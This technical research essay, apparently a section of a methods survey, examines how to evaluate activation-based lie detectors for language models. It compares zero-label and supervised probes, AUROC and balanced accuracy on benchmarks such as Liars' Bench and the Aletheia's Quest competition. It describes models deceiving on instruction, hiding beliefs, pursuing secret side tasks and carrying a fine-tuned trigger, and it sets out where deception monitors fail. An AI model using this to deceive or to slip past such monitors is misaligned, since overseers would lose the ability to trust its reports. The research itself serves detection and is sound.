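When Nyoma dropped the pairing on the smallest instruction-tuned model, its genuine errors also had a higher residual rank than its honest correct answers (0.208 against 0.176), so the measure partly reflected uncertainty. On Phi-3-mini, by contrast, every lie scored above every honest answer and every genuine error, so a single threshold would have separated the lies from the rest. This is encouraging, but it rests on 34 facts and one style of role-play.

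The design also doesn't establish what the measure responds to. Longer prompts tend to raise residual rank, and the role-play prompts were longer than the plain questions. Nyoma therefore padded the plain questions with repetitions of "Note:" until the lengths matched, and the lie still had the higher value in all 20 pairs. But repeating one word probably adds less variety to the activations than an instruction of the same length. The bluffing game is a better control because its honest and deceptive prompts were nearly the same length without padding. However, one prompt still asked for deception and the other for help, so the measure could be responding to the instruction.

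In a separate experiment with GPT-2, a much older model, Nyoma tested whether wrong answers alone raise the residual rank. One copy was fine-tuned to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared, and another to give only wrong answers. The first copy's residual rank was 0.165 with the trigger, compared with 0.077 for the second, so being wrong was not enough to raise the measure. However, the trigger was present in only one condition and could have contributed to the difference.

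A monitor normally sees one reply, with no indication of whether it is a lie. It could ask the question again in neutral terms and compare the two answers, but if both were honest, the rule would still pick one as the lie. To avoid this, the monitor would need a threshold for how large the difference has to be, which someone would have to set without labelled lies.

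## What a supervised probe can and cannot establish as an upper bound

A zero-label detector's score is hard to judge on its own. An AUROC of 0.80 is poor if the activations would allow 0.99, but close to the best possible if they would allow only 0.82. Researchers therefore train a supervised probe on the same kind of reply and use its score as an upper bound. Liars' Bench does this with its Upper-Bound Probe.

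The reasoning has three premises:

1. The supervised probe has target labels, from the same kind of reply as the test.
2. It searches the class of functions that the zero-label detector belongs to, such as all directions *w* applied to the average activation at one layer.
3. Training finds the best function in that class, or one nearly as good.

If all three are true, no zero-label direction in the class can do noticeably better on replies of that kind, because that direction was also available to supervised training, which found one at least about as good.

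### Labels on the right replies

The first premise rules out many supervised probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes in four sizes of Gemma 3 on three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deception by a role-played character, and answers that contradict the model's own estimate of the truth. The probes had AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00 on the kind of deception they were trained on, and between 0.15 and 0.87 on the other two. A probe trained on a different kind of deception can therefore score far below chance, and several zero-label directions beat such probes. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the beaten probes were trained without labels from the target setting.

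Labels can also describe the wrong property even when they come from the right replies. In Kumar's instructed set, 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these replies almost exactly as they scored real lies. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 on replies where the model had lied and 0.998 where it had not. The probe was evidently detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the instruction produced.

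With labels like these, a better lie detector can score lower. Suppose 40% of the replies labelled deceptive are honest, and a detector separates real lies from honest replies perfectly. It ranks every real lie above every reply labelled honest, but does no better than chance on the mislabelled replies, so its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A supervised probe that recognizes the instruction could score 1.00 on the same data. That 0.20 difference would not measure how well either one detects lies.

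### The same class of functions

Some detectors that look more complicated than a single direction still belong to the linear class. The selected detector of Al Zami and colleagues adds two scores after dividing each by its standard deviation. If the two directions are *u* and *k*, then

(*u* · *h*) / σ₁ + (*k* · *h*) / σ₂ = (*u*/σ₁ + *k*/σ₂) · *h*

The sum is therefore one dot product with one new direction, which a supervised linear probe at the same layer could also have found.

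Other choices take a detector out of the class. Residual rank, for example, isn't a linear function of the activations. Scoring a reply by its highest-scoring token, rather than the average over all tokens, also gives a different class, even if the direction stays the same. A supervised probe that uses the average therefore sets no upper bound on a detector that uses the maximum. When Al Zami and colleagues switched from the average to the maximum for their extended persona contrast at layer 40 of Llama, its recall at the benchmark's threshold rose from 0.41 to 0.55, averaged over five datasets.

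Training a supervised probe over a larger class of functions sometimes makes no difference. Kumar trained small neural networks as well as linear probes on the instructed lies, and both had AUROCs of at least 0.998. It made more difference in *Telling FIBS*, which compares four kinds of probe on agents that pursue a hidden task. On the largest model, Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes that read one token had an AUROC of 0.89, while two probes that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98. Enlarging the class can't make its best function worse, but training may need more labels to find that function.

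### The best possible probe and the trained one

The third premise is the weakest. Let *A*(*w*) be the AUROC that a direction *w* would have on an unlimited supply of target replies, and let *A*\* be the highest value any direction reaches. That value is the true ceiling. A trained direction *ŵ* and a zero-label direction *u* must both obey it:

*A*(*ŵ*) ≤ *A*\* and *A*(*u*) ≤ *A*\*

Neither inequality determines which of *A*(*ŵ*) and *A*(*u*) is larger. Testing the trained probe on held-out replies estimates *A*(*ŵ*), which shows that a score about that high is achievable. This score is a lower bound on the ceiling, although people commonly call it an upper bound. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says explicitly that the best score found in its experiments with given resources is a lower bound, since other methods might do better with the same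 resources.

The AUROC on the training replies doesn't help to estimate *A*\* either. With fewer replies than entries in the activation vector, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so we should expect a training AUROC of 1.00 whatever *A*\* is.

A worked example shows how far a trained probe can fall short. Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries, and the means for deceptive and honest replies differ by 3 standard deviations along one direction. All other variation is normally distributed noise, equally large in every direction. A probe that used the true direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. Researchers who don't know the direction can estimate it from *n* labelled replies, half of them deceptive, by subtracting the honest replies' mean from the deceptive replies' mean.

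Each mean comes from *n*/2 replies, so it has a sampling variance of 2/*n* in every dimension, and the difference between the two means has a variance of 4/*n*. This is a small error in any single dimension, but there are 4,096 of them, and the squared length of the total error is about 4 × 4,096 / *n*. The cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, is therefore about

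cos = 3 / √(9 + 4 × 4,096 / *n*)

Along the estimated direction, the two groups are only 3 × cos standard deviations apart. The AUROC is Φ(3 × cos / √2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Labelled replies | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 40,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| True direction | 1.00 | 0.98 |

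A zero-label direction whose cosine with the true direction is 0.50 would have an AUROC of 0.86. It would beat the supervised probe trained on 400 replies and lose to the one trained on 4,000. Any zero-label direction with a cosine above 0.42 beats the one trained on 400 replies. A random direction is unlikely to reach that by chance, because its cosine in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. But a persona contrast or some other sensible construction might reach it without any labelled lies.

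### Real activations and real training methods

Real activations are not isotropic, so these numbers do not carry over to any actual model. Unequal noise also limits a difference-of-means probe in a way that more labels can't fix. Suppose there are two dimensions, and the group means differ by 2 in each. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first dimension and 3 in the second. A difference of means weights the two dimensions equally, and its AUROC is 0.81 however many labels it uses. The best direction gives the noisier dimension one ninth as much weight as the other and has an AUROC of 0.93.

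Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured the size of this effect on real activations. Their probes detect hallucinations, meaning false content that the model needn't know to be false, so the results may differ for deception. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, and found that the variation within each group of replies was far from equal in all directions. Their average AUROCs for four ways of fitting a linear direction were:

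| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Difference of means, corrected for unequal noise (shrinkage linear discriminant analysis) | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |

Using the difference of means as the supervised reference would have put the ceiling at least 0.118 too low. The penalty alone accounts for 0.024. Lee and colleagues also tried whitening, a linear transformation that makes the variation equal in all directions before the probe is fitted. In principle, whitening leaves the available linear functions unchanged, but it changes which ones the penalty favours, and the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. Whether training finds nearly the best direction therefore depends on settings that papers often mention only briefly.

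Even with unlimited labels, supervised training may optimize a different quantity from the one used in the comparison. Logistic regression minimizes the average logarithmic loss over all the replies, whereas recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few honest replies with the highest scores. Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 lies a probability of 0.8 and each of 1,000 honest replies a probability of 0.1. A threshold between the two catches every lie with no false positives. If 11 of the honest replies score 0.9 instead, the average loss rises only from 0.164 to 0.176, and the AUROC falls only to 0.989. But a threshold that flags at most 1% of the honest replies must then be 0.9 or higher, so the probe catches no lies at all. A zero-label direction that avoided those 11 mistakes could easily have better recall than the probe that minimizes the loss.

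### The Upper-Bound Probe of Liars' Bench

The Upper-Bound Probe's result on HP-KR, the set of false denials of knowledge, shows what a supervised reference can establish and what remains open. The table gives the scores that Al Zami and colleagues report for several detectors at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged. The threshold is set to flag 1% of the Alpaca answers.

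| Detector | Trained on HP-KR labels | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-Bound Probe | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mean Probe, trained on instructed pairs | No | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Follow-Up Probe, read at the answer "No" | No | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Published persona contrast | No | 0.148 | 0.500 |
| Extended persona contrast | No | 0.882 | 0.500 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so a score of 0.95 means the Upper-Bound Probe flags roughly 90% of the lies or more. The activations at layer 20 therefore contain information that distinguishes most of the lies in HP-KR from the honest replies, and a lack of usable information can't explain the inversions of the Mean Probe and the published contrast.

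The result doesn't show that 0.97 is the highest AUROC a linear probe could reach. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed pairs, without HP-KR labels, and it reached 0.967 on HP-KR at layer 36. They singled out that layer only after seeing results, and the probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. Still, if a probe trained without HP-KR labels can match the Upper-Bound Probe by using a different layer, a probe trained with those labels at that layer would probably do better. HP-KR also has only 139 lies from Llama, so the Upper-Bound Probe cannot have trained on many.

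A high score on HP-KR may also have little to do with lying. Most of the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest replies claim it, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The Upper-Bound Probe scores about 0.05 higher than this rule. The probe's score is a ceiling for predicting this dataset's labels by any means, including the wording of the replies, and a zero-label detector might look weak beside it because the detector ignored that wording.

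### Whether more labels would raise the score

One way to check whether a supervised probe is near its ceiling is to plot a learning curve of its AUROC against the number of training labels. In the isotropic example, doubling the labels from 400 to 800 would raise the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88, and doubling from 4,000 to 8,000 would raise it from 0.96 to 0.97. If a zero-label detector trails the supervised probe by 0.02 but another doubling would add 0.06, the probe's current AUROC is a poor estimate of the ceiling.

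Goyal and colleagues plotted such curves for the instructed-deception set of Liars' Bench. For each of the benchmark's four models, they trained small neural networks on 100 to 3,000 transcripts and tested them on statements absent from the training data. Networks that used the hidden layer closest to the output had an average AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 8% to 2%. The result with 100 transcripts was much better than in the isotropic example, where 100 labels gave an AUROC of only 0.69. But a researcher who stopped at 100 transcripts would still have underestimated the ceiling by at least 0.06, and a zero-label detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would have seemed to exceed it.

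AUROC cannot exceed 1, so if a supervised probe scores 0.98, the ceiling must lie between about 0.98 and 1.00, whatever happens with more data. A score of 0.80 leaves a much wider range, so the shape of the learning curve matters much more.

*Telling FIBS* contains a curve with far more data. It assembles 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. It trains probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 of these and tests them on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent secretly works on a side task. On the three biggest models, the AUROC was still rising at the largest training set. Every training set included all 28 families, so the gains came from more examples and not from new families.

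This curve shows that a zero-label detector's lead over a supervised probe can depend on how much data the probe was trained on. A detector that beats a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts may lose to a probe of the same design trained on 153,000. The curve doesn't measure a strict upper bound, because the training data contain no labelled SHADE-Arena transcripts.

More training data does not always help a probe detect new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC of 0.67 on three other sets from Liars' Bench, even with the most data and full access to the hidden layers, compared with 0.99 on instructed deception. Performance on the three sets held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while performance on instructed deception kept improving. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were adapting to features of instructed deception,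 possibly including the instruction itself. The 28 families in *Telling FIBS* may have prevented this, because a feature found in only one family helps little with the others.

A curve that has levelled off shows only that the training method has reached its limit on the data, not that no other probe could do better. In the two-dimensional example with unequal noise, the difference of means levels off at 0.81, although another linear direction reaches 0.93.

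### A failure that better training data repaired

A supervised probe can also fail because its training replies are too similar. Kumar rewrote the test in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang, sarcasm and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. Probes trained only on plain replies were almost perfect on plain test replies, but the probes for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance on the restyled ones. Probes did worse on larger models than on smaller ones, which could suggest that scale makes deception harder to detect.

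Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the failure disappeared, as did most of the apparent effect of scale. Both models therefore already contained a linear direction that works across styles, but the original training data did not favor it over one that works only on plain replies.

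Nearly any zero-label detector would have seemed to exceed an upper bound set by the original probes on restyled replies. The repaired probes are a much better reference, but all of these lies were told on instruction. A direction that generalizes across styles may still detect the instruction to lie.

### Choosing the best of many probes on the test data

Another kind of ceiling comes from testing many detectors and reporting the best one for each dataset. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* does this with probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, where the deceptive instruction describes a particular kind of deception such as a bluff, an evasion or a hoax. On ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, the mean AUROCs were:

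| How the researchers chose the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| A standard pair of instructions for all datasets | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on 150 separate validation replies | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 |

The last figure, 0.797, is an upper bound on the score that any rule for picking one of these probes for each dataset could reach on these test replies. It does not limit detectors outside the set. The same researchers trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, which gave AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Combining candidates can also beat the best single candidate. Lee and colleagues got 0.954 by averaging the probes from five layers, chosen by cross-validation within the training data, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer picked with hindsight.

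Choosing the best probe on the test data also inflates its score, because the choice favors probes whose random errors raised their scores. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 16 measurements will be about 0.75 on average. When all the probes score the same replies, their errors tend to be correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller.

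*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested how much of the advantage was luck by splitting each dataset in half at random, choosing the best probe on one half and checking its rank on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. For instructed deception, the same probe ranked first every time, but for one of the MASK sets the rankings on the two halves were only weakly related. The probes therefore seem to specialize, though some of the increase from 0.721 to 0.797 is probably due to selection.

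In practice, nobody would have the labels to make this choice, so the researchers also generated test sets for 16 known kinds of deception. The probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 and ranked among the top three on 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, but it isn't a reliable way to pick the best probe.

Goyal and colleagues also select on the test data in some charts, which show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources. Half of the design consists of new random splits of the data, so the best run may be the one with the easiest test statements. Their line charts are a better basis for comparison because they show averages over the runs.

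### What the probe learned and what the model uses

A high supervised score can reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained the same probes to predict these tags. A probe can learn random tags only by memorizing which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

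| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorizing words. Selectivity also affects the choice of layer, because the layer with the best supervised score may just be the one where words are easiest to recognize. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

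The control must match the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could score well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an activation was recorded. The paper's control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves only position informative. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. For HP-KR, one could shuffle the labels among replies with the same wording. Wording alone gives about 0.92, so the Upper-Bound Probe's selectivity under this control would be only about 0.05.

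*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the random tags in a control task is due to the probe alone. The activations contain the identity of the word, so a method that extracts information well will also do well on the control task.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Al Zami and colleagues did this in 27 role-play scenarios where Llama had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Without intervention, the model disclosed the fact at a rate of 0.48. Pushing its activations towards the deceptive side of the extended persona contrast lowered the rate to 0.20. Pushing them equally far along the direction of a supervised probe trained on instructed pairs lowered it only to 0.39, and the 95% interval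 for this change included zero.

The experiment was small, with one answer per scenario and an AI assistant judging the disclosures, so it may have missed a modest effect of the supervised direction. The persona direction may also have worked by changing how the model spoke. A monitor only needs a direction that keeps predicting deception, whether or not the model uses it, but a direction with no role in producing the lie may be more likely to stop predicting deception when the circumstances change.

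### Interpreting the gap

If the supervised probe scores much higher than the zero-label detector, the activations contain a direction that predicts these labels better than the one the zero-label method found. This inference is fairly safe because it needs only a lower bound on the best achievable score, which even a badly trained probe provides. On HP-KR, the published persona contrast has an AUROC of 0.148 against the supervised probe's 0.97, so the conclusion is hard to avoid. But part of a large gap may come from the supervised probe picking up on wording, instructions or labelling mistakes peculiar to the dataset, which a general lie detector shouldn't rely on.

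A small gap between the zero-label and supervised scores is more ambiguous. If both scores are near 1, the zero-label detector is close to the best possible on those replies, which would be clear even without the supervised probe. If both are around 0.80, the activations may not contain enough information to do better, or the supervised probe may have had too few labels. A learning curve and a second training method can help distinguish these two explanations. Similar scores may also mean that both detectors use the same shortcut.

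When the zero-label detector scores higher, either at least one premise is false or the difference is due to chance in a finite test set. The supervised probe may have been trained in another setting, on a worse layer, with too few labels, or with a loss unrelated to the measure being compared. A supervised method could have selected the same direction, so the zero-label detector has not exceeded what supervision can achieve. Someone who has 400 labels and no prospect of more should still use whichever detector works better, and in the isotropic example this could well be the zero-label one.

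A supervised probe that does no better than chance is weak evidence that the activations contain no information about deception. Suppose deceptive and honest replies in the isotropic example differ by 1 standard deviation instead of 3. The true direction then has an AUROC of 0.76, but a difference-of-means probe trained on 400 labels reaches only 0.54, which would be indistinguishable from chance on many test sets. With 4,000 labels it would reach only 0.62. To make a convincing case that the information is absent, researchers would have to show that the probe still fails with many more labels, at other layers and with nonlinear classifiers. They would also have to show that the same procedure detects a signal of this strength when they plant one in the activations.

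## How to read balanced accuracy

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. Balanced accuracy scores the decisions it makes at that threshold:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

In the earlier example with three lies and four honest replies, the AUROC was 0.917. Balanced accuracy was 0.83 at a threshold of 0.65, 0.71 at 0.50, and 0.875 at 0.35.

A rule that ignores its input has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. If it flags a random share *q* of all replies, its recall and FPR are both *q*, so its balanced accuracy is (*q* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 0.5. This includes the rules that flag everything (*q* = 1) and nothing (*q* = 0).

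### Why not plain accuracy

Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. If π is the share of replies that are lies, then

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are lies, and a detector has a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. It catches 40 lies and passes 855 honest replies, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A rule that never flags anything is right about all 950 honest replies, so its accuracy is 95%. Their balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.50 are a much better measure of how well they detect lies. HP-KR is similarly imbalanced, with 2,000 honest replies out of 2,139, so flagging nothing there gives an accuracy of 93.5%.

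Balanced accuracy replaces π, the share of lies, with one half, so adding more lies of the same kind doesn't change its expected value. Cooney and colleagues report it for this reason. The estimate is still uncertain when one class has few examples. With 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies, a recall of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.064, the standard error is about 0.014, and nearly all of it comes from the small number of lies.

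The equal weights also imply a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. With 50 lies and 950 honest replies, missing one more lie lowers recall by 1/50, and wrongly flagging 19 more honest replies lowers accuracy on honest replies by the same amount. Balanced accuracy therefore counts one missed lie here as heavily as 19 false alarms, whether or not the user agrees.

Two detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested on Llama illustrate the problem. Averaged over five datasets, a supervised probe trained on instructed pairs had a recall of 0.28 and an FPR of 0.03. The sum of the published persona contrast and the knowledge direction had a recall of 0.41 and an FPR of 0.12. The sum has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.646 against 0.626. But if both detectors kept these rates on 1,000 replies, 50 of them lies, the sum would catch about six more lies and raise about 85 more false alarms.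 Someone who has to read every flagged reply might well prefer the supervised probe.

### The competition that reported both measures

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, shows how far balanced accuracy and AUROC can diverge. Cadenza Labs, whose researchers wrote Liars' Bench, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric. In *Red Team*, its call for dataset builders, Cadenza Labs asked for on-policy lies that met an agreed specification. Nine teams built datasets in advance, using the same belief-based definition of a lie as Liars' Bench, and other teams built the detectors.

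EleutherAI (2026), an open-source AI research group that entered the competition, reports that 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted entries, for a prize pool of $50,000. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and query a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The suspects came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles, such as terse or comic. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 transcripts.

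Detectors had to return both a score and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript, so both AUROC and balanced accuracy could be computed. The public leaderboard used two validation sets, Iris and Notus, and ranked teams by balanced accuracy for the first three weeks and by AUROC after that. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the page that invited applications, had already announced that mean AUROC on held-out test sets would decide the final ranking. After the switch, the leaderboard used the same measure as the final ranking, and a badly placed threshold no longer lowered a team's rank.

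EleutherAI published both measures for the competition's baseline detectors. The last two columns average over three model families and both validation sets.

| Baseline | AUROC, Iris with Qwen | Balanced accuracy, Iris with Qwen | Mean AUROC | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the transcript | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.445 | 0.495 | 0.567 | 0.512 |
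| Self-evaluation by the model | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Mean probe | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.538 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.632 | 0.555 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.565 | 0.502 |

The choice of measure can change which detector looks better. On Iris with Qwen, the follow-up probe has a higher AUROC than the judge but a lower balanced accuracy. On average, the mean probe has a higher AUROC than the follow-up probe but a lower balanced accuracy.

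The choice of metric can also change whether a test looks too easy. EleutherAI argue that the judge had plausibly solved Iris before the competition started, because its AUROC there averaged 0.961 over the three model families. They acknowledge that its balanced accuracy was much weaker, at 0.821. On Notus, most baselines were close to chance on both measures.

### Separating a bad threshold from a bad direction

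The did-you-lie probe has an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it ranks a lie above an honest reply in 85% of pairs, yet its balanced accuracy is no better than guessing. The threshold is at fault, because an AUROC this high guarantees that balanced accuracy at the best threshold is above chance.

Let *j* be the largest value of recall − FPR that any threshold achieves. The ROC curve can then never rise above the line recall = FPR + *j*, so the area under it is at most 1 − (1 − *j*)² / 2. Solving for *j* and using balanced accuracy = (1 + *j*) / 2 gives

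best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC) / 2)

The did-you-lie probe has an AUROC of 0.854, so some threshold must give it a balanced accuracy of at least 0.73 on these transcripts. By the same reasoning, the mean probe could have reached at least 0.84 instead of 0.635, and the follow-up probe at least 0.93 instead of 0.818. These losses come from the choice of threshold, but finding the better thresholds would take labels, so the bound doesn't provide a zero-label way to avoid them.

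The same thing happens on Liars' Bench. At layer 40 of Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' probe trained on instructed pairs has an AUROC of 0.936 on HP-KR, but it flags none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold. Its balanced accuracy at that threshold is 0.500, so it flags practically none of the honest replies either. A lower threshold would have raised balanced accuracy to at least 0.82.

The next table compares this probe with the knowledge-denial contrast, which subtracts the average of the six new honest roles from the average of the four roles that deny what they know. Both use the Alpaca threshold on HP-KR.

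| Layer | Supervised probe: AUROC | Supervised probe: balanced accuracy | Knowledge-denial contrast: AUROC | Knowledge-denial contrast: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.890 | 0.533 |
| 40 | 0.936 | 0.500 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| 44 | 0.828 | 0.500 | 0.908 | 0.757 |

The supervised probe ranks nearly all the lies too low at layer 20 and ranks them well at layer 40, but balanced accuracy can't distinguish these two cases. The probe needs its sign reversed at layer 20 and a different threshold at layer 40. For the knowledge-denial contrast, AUROC changes by only 0.03 across the three layers, while balanced accuracy changes by 0.38. The contrast ranks the replies about equally well at all three layers, but its threshold happens to classify them well at layer 40.

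Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a detector has more signal. Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo probe and their own did-you-lie probe on models fine-tuned to hide a belief. The median balanced accuracy was 0.52 for the Apollo probe and 0.65 for theirs, and they conclude that theirs retains more signal. But both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. Their probe is the better detector at the threshold they used, but these medians don't show that it ranks lies any better.

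### Tuning the threshold on the test data

A low balanced accuracy may be due to a poorly chosen threshold. But trying every threshold on the test replies and reporting the best result inflates the score, even when the detector has no signal. Choosing the best of many probes on the test data inflates it in the same way.

Suppose a detector assigns random scores to *n* lies and *m* honest replies. The best balanced accuracy over all thresholds is (1 + *D*) / 2, where *D* is the largest value of recall − FPR. Statisticians know *D* as the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap in one direction between the cumulative distributions of two samples. When both samples come from the same distribution and are large,

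P(*D* × √(*nm* / (*n* + *m*)) > *x*) ≈ exp(−2*x*²)

Integrating the right-hand side over all positive *x* gives the mean of the scaled statistic, √(π/8) ≈ 0.627. With 50 lies and 50 honest replies, the scaling factor is √(2,500 / 100) = 5. The average *D* is therefore about 0.627 / 5 = 0.125, and the average balanced accuracy is about 0.56.

Researchers who also choose the detector's sign on the test data can use the largest gap in either direction. The scaled mean is then √(π/2) × ln 2 ≈ 0.869, so *D* averages about 0.174 and balanced accuracy about 0.59. For samples of 50, the exact balanced accuracy is 0.558 with a fixed sign and 0.582 with a sign chosen on the test data. The approximation is slightly too high at this sample size but improves as the samples grow.

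| Lies | Honest replies | Threshold tuned | Threshold and sign tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.563 | 0.587 |
| 139 | 2,000 | 0.527 | 0.538 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.531 | 0.543 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.514 | 0.519 |

The second row uses the same group sizes as HP-KR. Its 2,000 honest replies do little to reduce the inflation, which depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. Averaging over several datasets doesn't remove the inflation if researchers tune the threshold separately on each one, because tuning always pushes the result upwards. The values in the table are averages, so a detector without signal will often score above them.

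A leaderboard permits a slower version of the same thing, because each returned score contains some information about the validation labels. Teams in Aletheia's Quest could submit every 30 minutes, and EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. EleutherAI found that two submissions near the top of the leaderboard could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. They began testing their methods on a separate collection of 28 datasets instead.

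The remedy is to choose the threshold on other data and keep it fixed. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written social media posts about disasters, chooses the threshold with the largest recall − FPR on a calibration set and applies it unchanged to the test data. This threshold also has the highest balanced accuracy on the calibration set. A supervised deception probe can use the same method, but a zero-label detector has no known lies to calibrate on, so it needs a rule like the Alpaca one.

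### A score of 0.910 for recognizing denials

Balanced accuracy can also be high for a detector that doesn't separate lies from the honest replies that matter most. The knowledge-denial contrast's 0.910 on HP-KR is the best result there among the zero-label detectors of Al Zami and colleagues. At the Alpaca threshold it flags:

- 88% of the 139 lies
- 95% of the 135 honest denials
- 0% of the other 1,865 honest replies, which claim knowledge

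The contrast flags 95% of the honest denials, compared with 88% of the lies. But only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses are denials, so its overall FPR is 0.95 × 135 / 2,000 = 0.064. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.88 + 1 − 0.064) / 2 = 0.908, which matches the published 0.910 up to rounding.

Changing the mix of honest replies changes the result, even if the contrast treats each kind exactly as before:

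| Share of honest replies that are denials | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.75% (as in HP-KR) | 0.064 | 0.908 |
| 25% | 0.238 | 0.821 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.703 |
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.465 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the ratio of lies to honest replies, but it does depend on what kinds of lies and honest replies the test contains. If every honest reply in the test were a denial, the contrast would do slightly worse than chance.

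The text rule that flags every denial does just as well. Its AUROC on HP-KR is 0.916, and its balanced accuracy is the same, because a rule with only two possible scores has a ROC curve with a single corner, and the area under that curve equals the balanced accuracy at the corner. The contrast's AUROC is 0.919, so the problem would not have shown up in either measure.

### What to report beside it

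A balanced accuracy means little unless the reader knows how the threshold was set. In Aletheia's Quest, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* stored its threshold and direction in the same frozen file, treating both as parts of one detector. Mistakes in setting a threshold can be large and hard to notice. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the Apollo probe's threshold, and correcting it lowered recall from the published 96% to 73.2%.

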